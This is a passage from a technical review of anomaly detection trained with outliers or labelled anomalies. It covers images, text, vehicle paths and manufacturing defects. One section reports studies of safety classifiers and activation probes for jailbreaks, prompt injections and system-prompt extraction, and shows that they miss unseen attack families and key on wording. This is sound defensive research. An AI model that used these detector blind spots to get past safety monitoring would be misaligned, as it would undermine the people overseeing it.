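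Variety does help, as this explanation predicts. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 detector with outliers from 10, 30 and 50 of the CIFAR-100 classes and measured the area under its precision-recall curve, which reflects how many flags are correct. The area was 78.5%, 85.1% and 85.3% respectively, so going beyond 30 classes added little. The greater need for outliers when normal data is varied also fits this explanation, since a more complicated region has more boundary to learn.

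However, this explanation cannot be literally true. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, which makes it a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and enclosing even one such point takes at least 3,073 others. ImageNet photographs are larger still, yet 256 outliers were enough on ImageNet. If the outliers surround anything, they do so in a much smaller space of features that the network learns.

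Even that may be more than the detector needs. Liznerski and colleagues trained a binary classifier to tell cars from beavers, and it was a competitive car detector on a test with no beavers. Beavers alone are unlikely to surround cars, so the features that separate cars from beavers probably also separate cars from frogs and ships. This is the weaker assumption from the previous section, that the known and unseen anomalies rank inputs in roughly the same order.

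That assumption fails for the damaged screws. The features that distinguish a screw from a cat are useless for distinguishing a good screw from a bent one, so training a network to reject cats need not teach it the difference. The 69 unfamiliar kinds of scene may be a milder case of the same problem, because most ImageNet outliers show objects or living things, which a network can reject without learning to tell one kind of scene from another.

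### Whether pretrained features already separate anomalies

Another explanation is that generalisation comes mostly from the network's earlier training. If a network has already learned features that distinguish thousands of things, unseen anomalies may be far from the normal data before the detector is trained on any outliers. The outliers are then needed only to set the boundary.

The best evidence for this comes from CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. Liznerski and colleagues used it as a detector with no further training, by checking whether an image was closer to the caption "a photo of a" followed by the normal class, or to "a photo of something". Its AUROC was 0.985 on CIFAR-10, 0.999 on the ImageNet classes and 0.971 on the birds. Further training with outliers raised this to 0.996 on CIFAR-10 and 0.975 on the birds, so most of the performance came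 from CLIP's original training.

It is unclear whether these anomalies were unseen. Liznerski and colleagues warn that the pretraining data may overlap in content with the test anomalies. They cite a check by CLIP's developers, who removed overlapping data and found an insignificant drop in performance on average. This suggests that copied test images mattered little, but even without copies, birds are not new to a model trained on captions about them. On handwritten digits, CLIP's AUROC was only 0.590 and training with outliers raised it to 0.960, so the outliers clearly did more there than place a boundary.

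Li and colleagues provide evidence that good features for detecting one kind of anomaly may be bad for detecting another. They took a network trained on ImageNet and kept only the 32 feature directions that worked best for detecting one set of unfamiliar classes. Mahalanobis distance in those directions was better at detecting that set, but worse at detecting textures and images of plants and animals. Training a detector on one set of outliers can therefore lead it to ignore features it needs for detecting others.

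Larger models reduce this problem only slowly. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features of both normal images and anomalies to estimate the best result any score based on those features could achieve. The largest model they tested was DINOv2 ViT-G/14, which was pretrained on internet-scale data. Even with its features, the classifier's AUROC was below 95% on the hardest dataset, and the best practical detectors scored lower.

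Pretraining cannot be the whole explanation. The networks that needed only 256 outliers had no pretraining, and Hendrycks and colleagues got better detection on CIFAR-10 by using outliers from the start than by adding them to a trained classifier. When catching 95% of anomalies, the first method wrongly flagged 6.2% of normal images and the second 9.5%.

### Training against the worst nearby outliers

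If a detector performs poorly because the collected outliers differ from the real anomalies, a developer could try to prepare it for anomalies somewhat unlike those collected. *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) presents a method based on this idea, with an error bound.

They measure the difference between two distributions with the Wasserstein distance W, which is the smallest average distance that one would have to move the points of one distribution to turn it into the other. Let R(w) be the total risk of a network with weights w: its expected classification loss on normal data, plus α times its expected outlier-exposure loss on the real, unseen anomalies. For ordinary outlier exposure, they prove that with high probability

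R(ŵ) ≤ min_w [ R_in(w) + α R_aux(w) ] + α L W(out, aux) + sampling error

Here ŵ are the learned weights, R_in is the loss on normal data and R_aux is the loss on auxiliary outliers. L limits how quickly the outlier loss can change with the input. The guarantee weakens in proportion to the distance between the auxiliary outliers and the real anomalies.

Distributional augmentation trains on the worst distribution within a radius ρ of the auxiliary one, which means the distribution there on which the network's outlier loss is highest. The bound becomes

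R(ŵ) ≤ min_w R_ρ(w) + α L max{ W(out, aux) − ρ, 0 } + sampling error

where R_ρ(w) is the risk with that worst distribution in place of the real anomalies. If the real anomalies lie within the radius, the middle term disappears.

Searching over all nearby distributions directly is impossible, but a mathematical duality reduces the task to moving individual outliers. At each training step, the algorithm does the following:

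1. It computes the features of a batch of outliers and adds a tiny random shift to each.
2. It adjusts each shift in ten small steps to raise the outlier loss, with a penalty for moving far.
3. It raises or lowers the penalty to keep the average shift near ρ.
4. It updates the network to be unsure about the shifted outliers and correct about normal images.

The bound assumes that both losses are bounded, that the outlier loss changes no faster than L allows, that the training samples are drawn independently from their distributions, and that training finds the best possible weights. The last assumption is doubtful for a deep network. L may also be so large that the bound is too loose to be useful. The bound also limits the average loss rather than the share of anomalies missed.

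Choosing the radius ρ is harder, because nobody can calculate W(out, aux) without knowing the real anomalies. Choosing a large ρ does not work, as the three Gaussians show. The distance between two Gaussians of equal variance is the distance between their means, so the known anomalies at N(3,1) are 6 away from the unseen ones at N(−3,1) but only 3 away from the normal data at N(0,1). Any radius large enough to include the unseen anomalies also includes the normal data, so the network would have to give both confident and unconfident predictions on the same inputs. Anomalies at N(5,1) are only 2 away, so a radius of 2 includes them without including the normal data. The method can therefore cover anomalies near the known ones, but not those on the other side of the normal data.

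In practice it helped most where ordinary outlier exposure missed more anomalies. Wang and colleagues used Tiny Images as outliers and five other datasets as anomalies. At a threshold that flags 5% of normal images, the average share of anomalies missed fell from 4.7% to 2.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 43.1% to 29.7% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 gain was uneven. The share missed fell from 46.7% to 19.4% for house numbers, but only from 16.3% to 16.1% for one of the scene datasets.

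The comparison also includes a nearest-neighbour detector that used no outliers but learned its features by a contrastive method. On CIFAR-100 it missed 45.2% of anomalies, almost the same as ordinary outlier exposure, but on CIFAR-10 it missed 13.0%, while outlier exposure missed 4.7%.

### From no outliers to thousands on text

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector for language models that can use any number of outliers, including none. A language model represents a text as a sequence of tokens, roughly words or parts of words, each with its own feature vector. Many detectors average these vectors and measure how far the average is from normal, but averaging can hide an anomaly. For example, a normal text with tokens at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and an anomalous text with tokens at (−1, 1) and (1, −1) both average to (0, 0). The AP-OOD detector learns weighted averages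 that focus on particular tokens. When outliers are available, it trains with the same kind of loss as hypersphere classification, so that normal texts have small distances and outliers have large ones.

They first applied it to a model that summarises BBC news articles, with general web text as outliers and other news, Reddit posts and chat dialogues as anomalies. Detection improved with more outliers, though as few as eight outliers were enough for most of the methods compared to detect Reddit posts and dialogues almost perfectly. They then applied it to an English-to-French translation model, with translated web pages as outliers. The table shows the AUROC and, in brackets, the share of anomalies missed when the detector flags 5% of normal texts.

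| Anomalies | No training outliers | With outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, average of 4 datasets | 0.989 (4.7%) | 0.999 (0.1%) |
| Translation, average of 8 datasets | 0.748 (75.3%) | 0.883 (49.4%) |
| Translation, Koran | 0.785 (91.1%) | 0.980 (11.6%) |
| Translation, medical texts | 0.802 (61.6%) | 0.813 (79.8%) |
| Translation, legal texts | 0.632 (89.2%) | 0.603 (95.9%) |

The summarisation model used 10,000 outliers and the translation model 100,000. On average the outliers helped in both tasks, but they made the detector miss more medical and legal texts at this threshold. The differences are much larger than the variation between training runs, and the same thing happened when the detector used features of the translated output. Training on a large and varied collection of outliers can therefore make a detector worse on particular unseen anomalies than training without outliers.

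Even for the version trained without outliers, Hofmann and colleagues chose the settings by testing candidates on a held-out set of the outliers, so it still counts here as a lightly supervised detector. They acknowledge that the choice of outliers shapes the boundary, and that results on a few datasets may not show how well a detector handles the many plausible inputs nobody has tested.

### What exposure costs the classifier

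Li and colleagues object to outlier exposure partly because of its effect on the classifier itself. They trained two ResNet-18 networks, which are common image classifiers of modest size, on CIFAR-10. One was trained normally, and the other was also trained on outliers from 597 ImageNet classes.

Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the tests with new classes. It did not help with handwritten digits from MNIST, and the paper suggests this is probably because the digits differ so much from natural photographs. This is a counterexample to the emoji result, where the benefit of training on natural-image outliers did carry over to artificial-looking anomalies.

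The exposed network also classified normal images less accurately, and under covariate shift its accuracy was more than 10% lower. Li and colleagues attribute these losses to the training objective, which makes the network unsure about a large and diverse set of inputs. The equivalent for a road-sign classifier would be detecting more foreign signs but misreading more German ones in fog. A developer who checked only the detector's AUROC would miss the drop in classification accuracy.

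Training on outliers need not reduce accuracy on normal images. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the outliers so that classification would hardly suffer, and the error rate of their CIFAR-10 network rose only from 5.16% to 5.27%. When they used outliers from the start of training, the error rate fell to 4.26%. The two teams used different outliers and training procedures, which may explain the disagreement. But these error rates are for ordinary test images, so the objection about covariate shift remains.

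## Training on a few known kinds of anomaly

Auxiliary outliers are plentiful and varied, but they may not resemble any fault the system will encounter. A developer's log of past incidents contains real examples, but of only a few kinds, such as French signs and frames from a camera with a cracked lens.

A detector can learn things from real incidents that it cannot learn from web photographs, such as the difference between a good screw and a bent one. But with these incidents as the training anomalies, p(x|out) has nearly all its mass in a few small regions, so the detector has to extrapolate for most other unusual inputs.

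### Where a classifier puts its boundary

*Toward Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Görnitz, Kloft and colleagues, 2014) argues that methods derived from a supervised classifier hardly detect new kinds of anomaly. A classifier learns what separates two groups, whereas a one-class method learns a description of the normal group. If the known anomalies all lie on one side of the normal data, the classifier can treat points on the other sides as normal, as in the three-Gaussian example. Many semi-supervised methods start from a classifier and add the assumption that nearby points share a label, but this doesn't help them detect a cluster of anomalies that appears only after training.

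They tested this on synthetic points in two dimensions. The normal data came from two Gaussian clusters and the training anomalies from one small cluster, but the test included two more clusters of anomalies. The methods they compared included a support vector machine (a standard classifier), a related semi-supervised method, and support vector data description (SVDD), an unsupervised method that fits a small ball around most of the training data and scores points by their distance from its centre. They measured the area under the ROC curve for false-positive rates up to 1%, scaled so that 100% is perfect.

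On the test with new clusters, both classifiers scored below SVDD, however much of the training data had labels. They were clearly better than SVDD when the training and test anomalies came from the same clusters. SVDD was hardly a good detector either, reaching only about 40% on the new clusters. The experiment confirms that the failure can happen, but the data were synthetic, and the result depends on where the new clusters were placed. The classifiers would have done better if the new clusters had been beyond the known one, as they did with the anomalies at N(5,1) in the Gaussian example.

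Görnitz and colleagues also ran an experiment on network intrusion. They recorded 145,069 web connections over ten days at a German research institute and generated attacks of 27 classes. Each training set had 966 normal connections and 34 attacks, each test set had 795 and 27, and no attack class appeared in both. They compared SVDD with two extensions of it that use labels:

| Method | Labels it uses | Score on disguised attacks |
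|---|---|---|
| SVDD | none | 70% |
| SVDD with attacks pushed outside the ball | attacks | about 75% |
| The team's hybrid method | attacks and normal connections | nearly perfect with 15% of the data labelled |

All three methods did about equally well on undisguised attacks, presumably because such attacks look so unlike normal traffic that labels add little. The table shows the results after the researchers disguised the attacks to resemble normal traffic.

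The intrusion experiment didn't include an ordinary classifier, so it can't confirm that classifiers miss new classes of attack. If anything, it shows how well a detector trained with a few labels can generalise to unseen classes. Labelling a random 15% of 1,000 connections would cover only about five attacks. The detector probably succeeded partly because all the attacks had the same kind of disguise, so a test attack from a new class could still share something important with the training attacks.

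### A classifier that learned "blue"

In *Reimagining Anomalies*, Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024) studied what a classifier learns from a narrow set of real anomalies. They used handwritten digits in seven colours. Normal data was every red digit, plus the digit 1 in any colour, so a green 7 was an anomaly but a green 1 was not. They trained one classifier with only the blue anomalies as examples, and another with the same loss and auxiliary outliers, which were handwritten letters in all seven colours.

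The classifier trained on genuine anomalies, all of them blue digits, had an AUROC of 0.75 on anomalies of every colour. The one trained on letters had 0.98, because although the letters were not genuine anomalies, they came in every colour. Deep SVDD, a neural-network version of SVDD trained without anomalies, averaged 0.77 over seven tasks of this type. Training on genuine anomalies of one colour therefore seems to have been little better than training on none.

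The 0.75 is an average over six anomalous colours, and the classifier had trained on one of them, blue. If it ranked blue anomalies perfectly and there were equal numbers of each colour, its AUROC on the other five would average about 0.70. Guessing on those five would have given about 0.58 overall, so the classifier probably learned something about the shapes of digits as well as their colour.

To see what each detector relied on, the researchers trained a network called a generator to change an anomaly as little as possible until the detector scored it as normal, producing a counterfactual image. For example, when the normal data was speed-limit signs, the generator turned a sign for the end of an 80 km/h limit into an 80 km/h limit sign.

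When the classifier was trained on letters, the generator made anomalous digits normal in both correct ways, by turning them red or reshaping them into ones. When the classifier was trained on blue anomalies, the generator roughly managed this for a blue zero, but its versions of a cyan five and a yellow eight did not look normal. Liznerski and colleagues conclude that the classifier was biased towards treating blue as anomalous. If the classifier already accepts a yellow eight as normal, the generator does not need to change it.

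These images are weaker evidence than the drop in AUROC, which doesn't depend on the generator. There are only a few images, and the generator may have trained on the same narrow examples as the classifier, so some of the odd results could be the generator's mistakes. The sign classifier's AUROC could drop in the same way if all its examples of foreign signs came from one dashboard camera, since it could learn to recognise the camera.

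### Sideways and random errors in vehicle paths

Colour is an artificial shortcut, and the effect is less uniform in a driving task. In *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories*, Jiao, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained detectors on one pattern of anomaly and tested them on another. A self-driving car uses the last two seconds of nearby vehicles' movement to predict where they will go, and small deliberate changes to that movement can make the prediction badly wrong. "Lateral" anomalies push the predicted path left or right, while "random" anomalies make the average error as large as possible, regardless of direction.

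The supervised detectors all ended in a support vector machine but used different features. The contrastive features came from a network trained to place normal scenes close together and anomalous scenes far from them. The semantic features described the driving, including whether a vehicle was turning and how closely it followed the one ahead. A third set was a compressed representation of the scene with no such predefined meanings. The table gives the AUROC on random anomalies.

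| Features | Trained on random anomalies | Trained on lateral anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Semantic | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Compressed, without meanings | 0.86 | 0.58 |

The last two detectors were almost tied on the kind of anomaly they had trained on. On an unseen kind, one lost four points and the other lost 28. A developer who tested only on known anomalies could not have told which would lose more. The semantic features described ordinary driving, which probably limited how far the classifier could specialise in sideways errors.

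An unsupervised detector, which used the semantic features and flagged paths that it reconstructed badly, had an AUROC of 0.81. The semantic classifier had the same AUROC when it was trained on one kind of anomaly and tested on the other, but its area under the precision-recall curve was slightly lower, at 0.58 against 0.61. The contrastive classifier beat the unsupervised detector on both measures, even when tested on the kind of anomaly it hadn't been trained on. So training on one kind of anomaly can still help detect another, at least when the two are this closely related.

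Conversely, Jiao and colleagues report that detectors trained on random anomalies still detected lateral ones relatively easily. Lateral anomalies were easier to detect to begin with, since the contrastive detector had an AUROC of 0.98 when trained and tested on them. Random anomalies may also be more varied, because errors in any direction can include errors to the side.

### Safety classifiers for language models

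The largest recent tests involve safety classifiers for language models. These classifiers check each prompt and flag harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) and prompt injections (instructions planted in an email or web page that the model will process). Ordinary prompts are the normal data. Developers have large public collections of known attacks, but people keep inventing new attacks. Researchers simulate these by leaving whole datasets or families of attack out of training.

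In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input, to detect malicious prompts. The 18 datasets contained 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin trained on all but one dataset and tested on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

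Results for single datasets varied much more. At its default threshold, the Llama probe caught 99% of the prompts in an unseen dataset of injections, but only 43% in an unseen dataset of harmful requests. A probe on a smaller model, Qwen-3.5-2B, caught none of those injections.

A probe could get a near-perfect score on familiar datasets by learning which dataset a prompt came from, because six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign. A separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the same activations with 89% accuracy. But when Fomin removed 14 features that looked like such shortcuts, the AUROC barely changed, so he does not claim that they cause the drop. He also tried seven standard remedies, including reweighting the datasets and removing the directions that identify them. The best raised accuracy by 0.7 points and the worst lowered it by 1.75.

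The drop reflects false alarms as well as missed attacks. The held-out datasets included ordinary prompts, and a probe trained without a collection of company emails flagged 17% of those emails. The overall AUROC also pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, whose scales may not match, and this could make it look worse than any single probe's.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on much less: one dataset of ordinary prompts and one of harmful prompts. The probes were more than 98% accurate on further prompts from the same datasets, but caught only between 0% and 43% of the prompts in two unseen harmful datasets. One probe flagged about 10% of unseen ordinary prompts and none of the prompts in one of these harmful datasets, which is worse than flagging prompts at random. This resembles the three-Gaussian example, where unseen anomalies looked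 more normal than the normal data.

The team then tested what the probes had learned:

- They rewrote harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same grammar, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of them.
- They rephrased those harmless prompts. The probes now accepted 83% to 100%, although the meaning had not changed.
- They tried harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged 40% to 80%.

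The probes therefore relied heavily on phrasing and vocabulary. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar datasets, which suggests that classifying them doesn't require much understanding of harm.

How much a detector's performance drops on new data also depends on its design. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), a classifier trained on one dataset and tested on another fell from 93.1 to 79.1 on F1, a measure that combines the true-positive rate with the share of flags that are correct. The paper's own method lost only 4 to 8 points. It reduces each prompt to seven numbers, which may make it less likely to learn the quirks of one dataset. Akinrele and Gowda (2026) found in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* that no detector was best in every outside test. Large neural models did best overall, but a simple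 word-based model was competitive on one of the harder sets.

Adding examples of the anomalies a detector missed can make it worse at catching others. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors on twelve families of jailbreak and varied the reference examples that some of the detectors use for scoring. Improving coverage of one family could worsen coverage of others. On some families, a detector had a high AUROC but caught few attacks at a strict false-positive rate.

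These studies show that supervised detectors lose accuracy on unfamiliar datasets. Few of the studies include an unsupervised detector, so most do not show that one would have done better. An AUROC of 0.912 is a large drop from 0.996, but an unsupervised detector might not match it.

### Kinds that share a cause

Supervised training does very well in some tests on held-out families. Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, trained a small language model to recognise jailbreaks, leaving out each of five types in turn. The model caught 92% to 100% of the jailbreaks of the omitted type. Three of the types belong to one broader group, so the model had always trained on close relatives of these, and it caught 96% to 100% of them. The lowest figure, 92%, was for the type least like the others.

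That test was easier than Fomin's in one respect. The jailbreaks of every type came from the same few collections, so the training data still included the held-out type's sources. Also, a classifier with just over 80% accuracy assigned most of the type labels, so some jailbreaks of the held-out type probably stayed in the training data.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports even better results for a detector of prompts that try to extract a system's hidden instructions. Trained on three of four attack families and tested on the fourth, it caught 99.98% of attacks on average with no false positives. All four families have the same goal, which may leave a common trace however the attack is written.

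Fomin measured how much training on related kinds of anomaly helps by leaving out whole categories of attack. Probes caught 71.1% of harmful requests when only the test dataset was missing from training, but 44.6% when the other dataset of harmful requests was missing too. Fomin attributes this large drop to the two datasets having very similar activations. For jailbreaks and injections planted in other material, removing the related datasets lowered detection by at most one point, and raised it by 9.9 points for one injection dataset. Training on one kind of anomaly therefore doesn't necessarily help detect another that goes by the same name.

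This fits the weaker assumption from the theory, that known and unseen anomalies rank inputs in roughly the same order. That is more likely when both are abnormal for the same reason. Training on frames from a camera with a cracked lens may well help the sign classifier detect a scratched lens, since both distort the image in similar ways, but it is unlikely to help with Chinese signs.

### Anomalies that come back

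Generalisation matters less if most future anomalies are of known kinds. Suppose that, at the same false-positive rate, a supervised detector catches a share a of known kinds and b of new ones, while an unsupervised detector catches a share u of both. The supervised detector catches more anomalies overall if the share of known kinds among future anomalies is above

(u − b) / (a − b)

In the three-Gaussian example, a is 0.91, b is practically zero and u is 0.85, so known kinds would have to make up more than about 93% of future anomalies. If the unsupervised detector caught only 40%, a share of 44% would be enough. A developer can estimate a from past incidents, but estimating b requires leaving some kinds of anomaly out of training, as in the tests above.

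Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, tested how quickly known jailbreaks go out of date as training data, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary prompts dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. They also retrained a detector every week on its own past decisions, with no new human labels. This cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

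Some of this success comes from how the dataset was built. It draws many of its jailbreaks from a website in proportion to their popularity, so the popular ones recur, and it leaves out jailbreaks written for a single use. Retraining the detector on its own decisions works only while attacks change gradually. If it accepts a completely new kind of attack, that attack enters the next round of training labelled as normal.

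Piet and colleagues built a monitor to catch such attacks without labelled jailbreaks. It tests whether a suspicious prompt makes a language model answer questions known to be harmful. They call it unsupervised, although it relies on that list of questions and so uses more than normal data. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, while the retrained detector missed 0.2%. But it caught some new kinds of attack that the retrained detector missed.

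## Adding labelled anomalies to a model of normal data

In the jailbreak study, the monitor and the retrained detector each caught attacks that the other missed. The usual way to build a single detector that catches both kinds is to start with a model of normal data, as an unsupervised detector does, and use labelled anomalies only to adjust it. An anomaly unlike any of the labelled examples should still get a high score, because it does not fit the model.

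*The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (2026), which audits anomaly detectors for graphs (data made up of linked points, such as accounts and the payments between them), goes further, arguing that a detector trained on one kind of anomaly can recognise another kind "only as a departure from normality". The vehicle-path results contradict this as a general rule, because training on sideways errors helped a detector find random ones. The claim is more plausible when the two kinds have little in common, like a cracked lens and a Chinese sign.

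### Deep SVDD: pulling normal data towards a centre

Deep SVDD, which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, introduced, is the unsupervised starting point for much of this work. It trains a network to place all normal inputs close to one point in its feature space. The simpler of its two versions minimises

L(W) = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖²

Here x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs, which are assumed to be mostly normal, φ(x; W) is the feature vector that a network with weights W computes for x, and c is the centre. The second term penalises large weights. Wₗ are the weights of layer l, ‖Wₗ‖² is the sum of their squares, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The anomaly score is an input's squared distance from the centre, ‖φ(x; W) − c‖².

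If the network mapped every input to c, the first term would be zero, but the score would be useless. Ruff and colleagues call this "hypersphere collapse" and prove that it is an optimal solution if training can also move c, or if any hidden layer has a bias term (a constant added to its output). They therefore leave out the bias terms and fix c before training. The network starts with the weights of the compressing half of an autoencoder they have already trained, and c is the network's average output with those weights.

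Even without a collapse, the loss only trains the network to find what normal inputs have in common, not to keep the features that would reveal an anomaly. Labelled anomalies can supply information about those features.

### Deep SAD: pushing labelled anomalies away

*Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* adds a term for labelled examples. The resulting method, Deep SAD, minimises

L(W) = 1/(n+m) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + η/(n+m) Σⱼ ( ‖φ(x̃ⱼ; W) − c‖² )^ỹⱼ + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wₗ‖²

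The training data now includes n unlabelled inputs xᵢ and m labelled inputs x̃ⱼ. The label ỹⱼ is +1 for a normal input and −1 for an anomaly, and η sets the weight of the labelled inputs. For a labelled normal input, the exponent +1 leaves the squared distance unchanged, so training pulls the input towards the centre. For an anomaly, the exponent −1 inverts the squared distance, so training pushes the anomaly away. With no labelled data, the formula reduces to Deep SVDD.

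Because the loss uses the inverse of the squared distance, the push on an anomaly weakens as the anomaly moves away from the centre. An anomaly at distance 0.5 adds 4 to the sum, one at distance 2 adds 0.25, and one at distance 10 adds 0.01. The researchers also tried subtracting the squared distance, but that loss has no lower limit, and training diverged. As in hypersphere classification, the loss pushes anomalies away from the centre without favouring any direction.

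In the main experiment, one class of CIFAR-10 was normal, one other class supplied the labelled anomalies, and the test included all nine anomalous classes. The table gives the average AUROC and includes Görnitz and colleagues' extension of SVDD, applied directly to the pixels.

| Labelled anomalies, share of training data | Deep SAD | Görnitz and colleagues' method | Binary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
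| 0% | 0.609 | 0.620 | – |
| 1% | 0.726 | 0.730 | 0.556 |
| 5% | 0.779 | 0.715 | 0.635 |
| 10% | 0.798 | 0.701 | 0.677 |
| 20% | 0.819 | 0.674 | 0.805 |

These figures mix one known class with eight unseen ones, but they still put a lower limit on generalisation. Even if Deep SAD, with 5% labelled anomalies, had ranked the known class perfectly, it would have needed an AUROC of about 0.75 on the other eight to average 0.779 over nine equally large classes. The labels therefore raised its average AUROC on unseen classes by at least 14 points, though it may have fallen on some of them.

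Starting from a description of normal data does not guarantee this. The method of Görnitz and colleagues got steadily worse with more labelled anomalies from the same class. On handwritten digits, its AUROC fell from 0.966 with 1% labelled anomalies to 0.872 with 20%. On clothing, the older SVDD had an AUROC of 0.928 with no labels, while Deep SAD never exceeded 0.913. That comparison favours SVDD somewhat, because the researchers tuned its settings on a tenth of the test data.

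### How strongly the labels should count

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *AnoOnly*, scored known and unseen classes separately in a similar test on CIFAR-10. They suspected that the many normal inputs dominate Deep SAD's loss, so the few labelled anomalies have too little influence. One remedy is to repeat the anomalies during training. Their remedy, AnoOnly, removes the loss on normal data. The table gives the AUROC on known classes, then on unseen ones.

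| Known classes | Deep SAD | Deep SAD, anomalies repeated | Deep SAD with AnoOnly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.722 / 0.688 | 0.921 / 0.721 | 0.934 / 0.717 |
| 3 | 0.669 / 0.654 | 0.812 / 0.751 | 0.835 / 0.789 |
| 5 | 0.651 / 0.635 | 0.809 / 0.776 | 0.826 / 0.799 |

Giving the anomalies more influence improved detection of unseen classes too, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that learning too little from the anomalies was a bigger problem here than overfitting to them. With one known class, though, repeating the anomalies added 20 points on that class and only 3 on the others. With five known classes, the gap between known and unseen classes almost closed. The comparison includes no detector trained without labels, so it does not show how much the labels contributed to performance on unseen classes.

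AnoOnly still keeps a simple description of normal data through a batch-normalisation layer, which shifts and scales the features so that each training batch has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Almost everything in a batch is normal, so this holds normal data in place while the loss pushes the anomalies away. Without that layer, the average AUROC over ten image and text datasets dropped from 0.849 to 0.530, close to chance.

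### Pushing anomalies only past a margin

Yao, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Explicit Boundary Guided Semi-Push-Pull Contrastive Learning for Supervised Anomaly Detection*, think the danger lies in pushing known anomalies as far away as possible, which can fit the detector too closely to them. Their method sets a boundary using normal data alone and pushes the anomalies just beyond it:

1. It trains a normalising flow on the features of normal images. A flow is a reversible network that turns a complicated distribution into a Gaussian, which makes it possible to calculate the exact log-likelihood, log p, of any feature vector.
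2. It sets the boundary b at a low percentile of the normal log-likelihoods, such as the first. About 99% of normal training features are then above b.
3. It continues training on normal and anomalous features together, with an extra loss.

The extra loss is

Σᵢ | min(log pᵢ − b, 0) | + Σⱼ | max(log pⱼ − b + τ, 0) |

where i runs over normal features, j over anomalous ones, and τ is the width of the margin. The method first rescales the log-likelihoods to run from −1 to 0. Suppose b is −0.3 and τ is 0.1. A normal feature at −0.35 adds 0.05 to the loss, and one at −0.2 adds nothing. An anomalous feature at −0.25 adds 0.15, but one at −0.45 is already past the margin and adds nothing, so training leaves it alone. In Deep SAD the push fades with distance, while here it stops completely.

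Yao and colleagues tested this on photographs of manufactured goods, training on ten examples of one kind of defect and testing only on the other kinds. They compared the method with the same flow trained without anomalies, and with a variant that uses an ordinary contrastive loss to push anomalies much further away.

| Product | No anomalies | Full push | Push past a margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
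| Metal nut | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Capsule | 0.941 | 0.868 | 0.988 |
| Screw | 0.885 | 0.823 | 0.947 |
| Transistor | 0.984 | 0.933 | 0.994 |

This is good evidence that the way a detector uses its labels matters. On screws, the same ten examples made detection of unseen defects six points worse with one loss and six points better with the other. Yao and colleagues suggest that the full push biases the network toward high scores in general, including for normal features.

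A separate test measured how much training on easier defects helps to detect difficult ones. On a set of difficult defects, the flow had an AUROC of 0.948 when trained without anomalies, 0.984 when trained with examples of difficult defects, and 0.971 when trained with only easier kinds. Training with the easier kinds therefore gave nearly two-thirds of the gain.

The advantage over unsupervised detectors in general is smaller. When the examples came from all kinds of defect, the method averaged 0.993 over 15 products, compared with 0.968 for the flow without anomalies. But two other detectors trained without anomalies, PatchCore and CFA, reached 0.988 and 0.989.

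### Open-set supervised detection

*Catching Both Gray and Black Swans* (Ding, Pang and Shen, 2022) named this task open-set supervised anomaly detection and introduced a test for it. The developer has many normal examples and a few examples of some kinds of anomaly, and the detector has to find both those kinds ("gray swans") and new ones ("black swans").

The method, DRA, computes four scores from shared features. The first part of the network learns from the known anomalies. The second learns from artificial anomalies, which are made by pasting altered patches into normal images or, for medical data, taken from an outside dataset. The third subtracts the average features of five normal images and looks for anomalies in what remains. The fourth learns what normal images look like as a whole. The anomaly score is the sum of the first three scores minus the fourth.

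Ding and colleagues ran two experiments, each with ten example anomalies. In the first, they drew the examples at random from all kinds, so most anomalies in the test data were of known kinds. In the second, all ten examples came from a single kind, and the test data contained only other kinds. They compared DRA with DevNet, an earlier supervised method trained to score anomalies far above normal data, and with KDAD, which uses no anomalies. *Mixture Prototype Flow Matching for Open-Set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) reports results for a newer method on the same unseen kinds. Where the table gives two figures, the first is for mostly known kinds and the second is for unseen kinds.

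| Images | KDAD | DevNet | DRA | Newer method, unseen only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet | 0.774 / 0.779 | 0.867 / 0.847 | 0.940 / 0.935 | 0.966 |
| Metal nuts | 0.743 / 0.734 | 0.991 / 0.965 | 0.997 / 0.945 | 0.983 |
| Fabric | 0.576 / 0.580 | 0.887 / 0.683 | 0.893 / 0.733 | 0.816 |
| Solar cells | 0.744 / 0.737 | 0.846 / 0.702 | 0.845 / 0.766 | 0.832 |
| Mars rover photographs | 0.642 / 0.644 | 0.790 / 0.588 | 0.848 / 0.695 | 0.815 |
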